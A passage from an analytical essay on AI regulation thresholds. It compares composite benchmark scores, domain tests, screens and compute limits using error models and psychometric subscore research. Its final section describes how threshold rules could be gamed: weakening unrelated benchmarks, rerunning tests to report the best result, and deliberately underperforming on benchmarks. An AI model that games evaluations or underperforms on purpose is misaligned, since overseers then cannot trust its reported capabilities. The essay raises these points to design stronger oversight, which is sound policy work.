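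Companies can also change their rules as their models approach a threshold. OpenAI said in its 2025 framework that it expected to update the document before any model reached a Critical level. On August 18, eleven days after announcing that Astra might have reached that level, the company was still rewriting the framework. In September, it confirmed the Critical rating and said in the same announcement that its safeguards were sufficient for release.

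Rivals' behavior can weaken the safeguards too. If another company releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection, OpenAI's framework lets it relax its own requirements. To do so, OpenAI has to acknowledge the change publicly, remain more protective than the other company and judge that overall risk won't meaningfully increase. Anthropic says it can't follow its recommendations for the industry on its own. A legal requirement that applied to every developer would remove much of the pressure to relax safeguards.

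Outside testing is the best answer to complaints about self-assessment. SecureBio, for example, found a gap in GPT-6.2 Astra's refusals. But it received access on October 26 and delivered its final report on November 13, four days before the release, which left little time to design new tests or repeat a surprising result. The EU code also generally expects developers to use qualified independent evaluators, with exceptions such as when a developer can't find any.

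Anthropic requires a full external review of a risk report only if the report covers a model that has crossed its threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, can also request a review and must approve the reviewers, who may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers see a nearly complete report and publish their disagreements. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final decision on whether the risk assessment is adequate. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on comparisons with competitors, the board and the trust must also approve the decision.

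## How uneven abilities change the errors of each kind of threshold

A threshold can fail by missing a dangerous model or by restricting a harmless one. How often each happens depends on how uneven models' abilities are, and a simple error model shows by how much. Measure all abilities in the same units and write

ability in a domain = composite score + deviation

Across AI models, the deviations follow a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of s, the residual scatter. The forum post *a benchmark is a sensor* similarly assumes that each benchmark's scores scatter by a constant amount around the value the ECI predicts. An ability becomes dangerous when it reaches the trigger level, which for simplicity is the same in every domain.

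Suppose an AI model's composite score is one unit below the trigger. An ability is already dangerous if it is more than one unit above the composite score. The chance of that, p, is the area under the bell curve more than 1/s standard deviations above the mean. With four independent domains, the chance that at least one ability is dangerous is 1 − (1 − p)⁴.

| Residual scatter (s) | A given domain is dangerous | At least one of four is dangerous |
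|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 9% |
| 1 | 15.9% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 25.2% | 69% |

The table simplifies by treating the deviations as independent. Cyberattack and automated AI research both require programming, so a model unusually good at one is probably good at the other. If the deviations in all four domains correlated at .5, the 50% in the table would fall to about 37%. If the composite were the average of these same four domains, the deviations would add up to zero, and the 50% would rise to about 58%.

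The table also treats the composite score as exact. If the score has a standard error of 0.5 and s is 1, the total scatter is √(1² + 0.5²), or 1.12, and the chance for one domain rises from 16% to 19%.

A composite threshold placed at the trigger level errs mostly by missing dangerous abilities, which it often does in models that score below it. One unit above the threshold, with s at 1, the chance that none of the four abilities is dangerous is 0.159⁴, or 0.06%, so a model there almost always needs some safeguard, but it may not need every one. Safeguards against biological weapons would be unnecessary for 16% of models at that score.

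### Why weaker correlations don't settle the question

These errors depend on s and on the model's distance from the trigger, not on the share of variance that a general factor explains. If the spread of models' general levels grew by half and s rose from 1 to 1.5, the correlation between two domains would stay the same, but the chance that a given domain is dangerous one unit below the trigger would rise from 16% to 25%.

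Range restriction lowers the correlation between abilities among top models without changing the chance of a mistake about a model at a given score. Evidence that abilities correlate less at the frontier is therefore not enough to reject a composite threshold. However, if most of a group of closely matched models score just below the trigger, a regulator will make more mistakes in total, even though the chance of a mistake at any given score is the same.

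Real differentiation could raise the errors in two ways. Residual scatter might grow with ability, which would move the strongest models down the table. Or loadings might fall, so that ability in a domain rises less with each unit of the composite. If an ability rises by only 0.6 units per unit of the composite near the trigger, a model one unit below the line averages only 0.6 units below it in that domain. The chance of danger then rises from 16% to 27%, with s still at 1.

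A regulator therefore needs an estimate of s among strong models. Epoch AI puts its single-domain scores on the same scale as the general ECI, so the differences between them could provide that estimate. If the differences between models' cyber and general scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, and measurement error alone would produce 6, s would be √(10² − 6²), or 8 points. These numbers are illustrative, but 8 points is also the rough error in the earlier example based on METR's time horizons.

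### The costs of separate tests

Testing each domain separately avoids the composite's scatter but adds other errors. If each of four independent tests gives a false alarm for 5% of harmless models, about 19% of models that are harmless in every domain will set off at least one alarm (1 − 0.95⁴). A regulator could hold the total to 5% by allowing each test a false-alarm rate of only 1.3%, but the stricter cut-offs would miss more dangerous models. If a dangerous ability is two standard errors above a harmless one, lowering a test's false-alarm rate from 5% to 1.3% reduces its chance of detecting that ability from 64% to 41%.

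Confirming every alarm with a second test has a similar drawback. If the tests' errors were independent, total false alarms would fall from 19% to 1%, but two tests that each detect a dangerous ability 90% of the time would both detect it only 81% of the time. Tests that use the same tools and tasks tend to make the same errors, so the real reduction in false alarms would be smaller.

Separate scores are also noisier than a composite. If four domain scores each have an independent standard error of 1 unit, their average has a standard error of 0.5. A regulator who replaces a precise composite with four noisy domain scores could know less about each domain than they could have inferred from the composite.

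### Haberman's criterion

Exam boards have the same problem when they decide whether to report a subscore, the score on one part of an exam. Haberman (2008), in *When Can Subscores Have Value?*, proposed guidelines based on squared error. A subscore adds value if it estimates a person's true ability in that part more accurately than the total score does. This requires

reliability of the subscore > r² × reliability of the total score

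where r is the correlation between the person's true ability in that part and their true total, and reliability is the share of a score's variance that isn't measurement error.

*An NCME Instructional Module on Subscores* (Sinharay, Puhan and Haberman, 2011) applied the criterion to an exam for future elementary school teachers, with 30 questions in each of four subjects. The table shows how much of the variance in true ability each estimate accounts for.

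| Subject | Subscore alone | Total score alone | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading and language arts | .71 | .72 | .80 |
| Mathematics | .85 | .76 | .87 |
| Social studies | .67 | .74 | .79 |
| Science | .72 | .79 | .83 |

Mathematics is the only one of the four subjects in which the subject's own score predicts a candidate's true ability better than the total does. An estimate that combines both scores is best in all four. For an imaginary candidate with 12 points in mathematics and a nearly average total, the estimated true mathematics score is 13.1 from the mathematics score alone, 18.3 from the total alone and 14.4 from both.

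Shorter tests give less reliable subject scores. Sinharay and colleagues split the exam into versions with ten questions per subject. Of 6,035 candidates whose science scores were in the bottom quarter on one version, 34% scored above that range on another. Science scores on one version correlated more strongly with total scores on the other (.50) than with science scores on the other (.42).

Sinharay (2010), in *When Can Subscores Be Expected To Have Added Value?*, tested the criterion on real and simulated exams. According to a summary by Sinharay and colleagues, 16 of the 25 real exams had no subscore that added value. In the simulations, subscores needed about 20 questions each to add value, and had to correlate with one another below about .85 after correction for measurement error.

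AI benchmarks seem to meet the second condition. Epoch AI found a median correlation of .68 between categories, or about .70 after correction if the benchmarks are as reliable as those in Ilić and Gignac's study. The first condition is harder to meet for dangerous abilities, because good tests of them are expensive and often short. The newer version of ExploitBench, with 20 flaws, barely meets it. *Added Value of Subscores* (2026) adds that Haberman's method doesn't account for sampling variability, which makes its results uncertain when only a few models have taken a test.

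In the error model, an exact composite misjudges an ability by a typical amount, s, and a domain test misjudges it by its standard error, e. If models' general levels vary widely, the criterion simplifies to this: the domain test adds value when e is less than about s. When abilities are uneven, s is large, so even a fairly noisy test can add value. If s is only 0.5, a test with a standard error of 1 is a worse guide than the composite.

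The composite and the domain test can also be combined. Suppose s and e are both 1, the composite is one unit below the trigger, and the domain test result is half a unit above it. The best estimate of the ability is their average, a quarter of a unit below the trigger, with a standard error of 0.71. The chance that the ability is dangerous is 36%, compared with 16% from the composite alone.

### Four designs

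Schools that select gifted students also have to combine several scores. McBee, Peters and Waterman (2014), in *Combining Scores in Multiple-Criteria Assessment Systems*, studied rules that require a high score on every test, on any test, or on average, and how each affects the number and mix of students selected. Regulators of AI can choose among similar rules:

- **Composite only.** Safeguards apply once the composite score reaches the trigger level.
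- **Any domain over its limit.** Every model takes every domain test, and one high result is enough for safeguards to apply.
- **Composite as a screen.** Models above a lower composite score take the domain tests, which determine the safeguards.
- **Composite with a floor.** The screen and tests work as above, but every model over the screen also gets a minimum set of safeguards, even if it passes every test.

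The next table compares the designs for s = 1 and four independent domains. It assumes that each domain test detects a dangerous ability 90% of the time and gives a false alarm 5% of the time, and that the screen is 1.645 units below the trigger. The percentages are shares of all models with the given composite score. "Missed" means that a model has a dangerous ability but sets off no alarm.

| Design | Missed, 1 unit below the trigger | False alarms, 1 unit below | Missed, 3 units below | False alarms, 3 units below |
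|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composite only | 50% | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Any domain | 3% | 9% | 0.05% | 18% |
| Screen, then domain tests | 3% | 9% | 0.5% | 0% |

The floor has the same figures as the screen for the four listed dangers, but it also places minimum safeguards on every model over the line. Near the trigger, domain tests are clearly worth their false alarms. Three units below the trigger, they produce about 40 false alarms for each additional dangerous model they find, so a screen is the better choice for ordinary models.

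The screen's margin below the trigger depends on s. If the margin is 1.645s, a model exactly at the screen has a 5% chance of being dangerous in any given domain, and weaker models have a lower chance. Across four independent domains, a model at the screen has a 19% chance of at least one dangerous ability. Reducing that to 5% requires a margin of 2.23s.

If s is 8 ECI points, the margin is about 13 points for one domain (roughly nine and a half months of progress at the frontier's recent pace) and about 18 points for four (roughly thirteen months). *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier systems as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. If danger begins at the level of today's best model, a screen based on that definition would be wide enough for one domain and slightly too narrow for four.

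A threshold on training compute needs a wider margin than one on a composite score. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) explains that compute correlates imperfectly with loss, loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk. Each step adds scatter. If compute predicts the composite with a scatter of 1 unit, and the composite predicts a dangerous ability with a scatter of 1 unit, the total scatter is √2, or 1.41 units, and the margin for one domain grows from 1.6 to 2.3 units.

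The paper recommends using compute only as an initial filter and capability tests to decide which safeguards a model needs. It compares this to the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires a risk assessment from platforms with at least 45 million monthly users. It also suggests a roughly tenfold safety buffer to allow for later improvements to a trained model. Anthropic's proposal to lower the threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP would add a margin of the same size. A tenfold margin keeps the miss rate at 5% if the compute behind a given dangerous ability varies between models by a factor of about four (one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale).

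IT之家 reports McCandlish's view that a compute threshold has already missed a case, because relying on 10²⁶ FLOP alone left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation.

A composite screen can apply only after training. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Kaplan suggests a partial remedy that combines his proposed measures with a plan from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Under Amodei's plan, developers would wait for a time after training before using an internal model that advances the frontier to build stronger AI. Evaluators could run the domain tests during that pause.

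The floor covers dangers that have no test. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes compute thresholds partly because of such dangers. In the error model, a fifth, unlisted ability has a 16% chance of being dangerous one unit below the trigger and an 84% chance one unit above it. In either case, an AI model could pass all four listed tests, but a floor would still place it under some supervision.

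Nobody knows the trigger level for an unlisted danger, so a regulator can't calculate the right height for a floor. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) warns that thresholds center on what people can measure, even when the underlying risk can't be fully measured. This uncertainty is a reason to keep the floor's duties light. *Training Compute Thresholds* recommends pairing cruder measures with cheaper and less definitive requirements. Incident reports, protection against theft and a broad search for new abilities would fit.

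### Specialized models

The bell curve does not describe models that someone has deliberately made uneven. With s at 1, a deviation of four units should occur in about one case in 30,000, but a developer can produce one by training a modest model intensively on a single subject. If such a model's composite score is four units below the trigger, the composite-only design misses it, and so do the screen and the floor, because no practical margin is four units wide.

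Biology already has models of this kind. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* describes an earlier assessment of 57 advanced tools for tasks such as designing proteins, which rated 13 of them "Red" for high concern. A tool that only designs proteins can't take most of the language benchmarks in a composite, so it would have no meaningful score. It would also probably fall below a compute threshold, since *Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that such tools need about a hundredth of the training compute of general-purpose models.

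Combining scores makes this problem worse. Suppose a specialist's composite score is four units below the trigger, its domain test score is half a unit above, and s and e are both 1. The weighted estimate is 1.75 units below the trigger, which implies a chance of danger below 1%. The calculation treats the high test result as probably luck because it assumes the model is ordinary. A regulator can use combined estimates for general-purpose models but should judge specialists by their domain results alone.

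Only the any-domain design covers specialist models, and it works only if someone tests them. Testing every small model would be expensive and would produce about 185 false alarms for every 1,000 harmless models. Published research is unlikely to supply these tests. In *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, the 12,668 entries in one analysis included 11 coding specialists and no models fine-tuned for clinical, legal or educational use.

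A more practical rule would send a model straight to the relevant test if its developer trained it mainly on biology or cyberattack data, or sells it for such work. Other models would still go through the screen first. A former US executive order did something similar by setting a separate compute threshold for biology models. *Training Compute Thresholds* expresses uncertainty about that approach, because data quality matters more for biological tools and a low threshold would cover many developers. A rule based on purpose avoids the data quality problem but would still cover many developers.

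### How developers could game each design

A developer can get under a composite threshold by weakening abilities unrelated to the danger. If the composite is an average of twelve benchmarks, losing 30 points on each of two lowers it by 5 points and does not affect the model's cyber skills. Kaplan's argument that a low composite means a worse product holds only if customers want the lost abilities. A company that sells a cyber model may not care how much the model knows about history. Under a limit on pretraining loss, a developer can make progress without deception. Lorica reports Anthropic's concern that laboratories could use the time under such a limit to find better ways to train.

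Domain tests create a better incentive. A developer can lower its biology score by removing dangerous knowledge, which is what the rule is meant to achieve. The risk is that the score falls while the ability remains, and few customers would notice or object to a poor score on weapons tasks. A developer could easily cheat by repeating a test and reporting only the most favorable result. If a test detects a dangerous ability 90% of the time, and runs are independent, there is a 41% chance that at least one of five runs will miss it.

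Companies can also choose thresholds that suit them. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, found that published thresholds differ so much that outsiders have trouble verifying whether a model has crossed one. They warn of a race to the bottom and propose common thresholds, based on expected harm for cyber and biological misuse, given how the developer releases the model, and on the observed rate of AI progress for automated AI research. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors define their own measures instead of checking the ones a company has selected, and would standardize contracts so that companies can't shop for a favorable auditor.

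Under a screen, a developer can avoid safeguards by keeping the composite score low or by doing well on the domain tests. A wide margin makes it harder to keep the score low enough. With s at 1, a model exactly at the trigger level has to lose more than 1.6 units of its composite score to get under the screen, while any loss would be enough under the composite-only design. Random domain tests of models below the screen would add some risk of discovery.

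A developer that can manipulate the number that triggers the floor can avoid the floor, so a regulator could use two numbers, training compute and a composite benchmark score, and apply the floor if either is high. *Training Compute Thresholds* describes compute as harder to manipulate than a benchmark score, because using less of it with the same methods produces a weaker model. A developer with a large training run could not avoid the floor by deliberately underperforming on benchmarks. A developer with unusually efficient methods could stay below the compute threshold, but its model's composite score would still be high.
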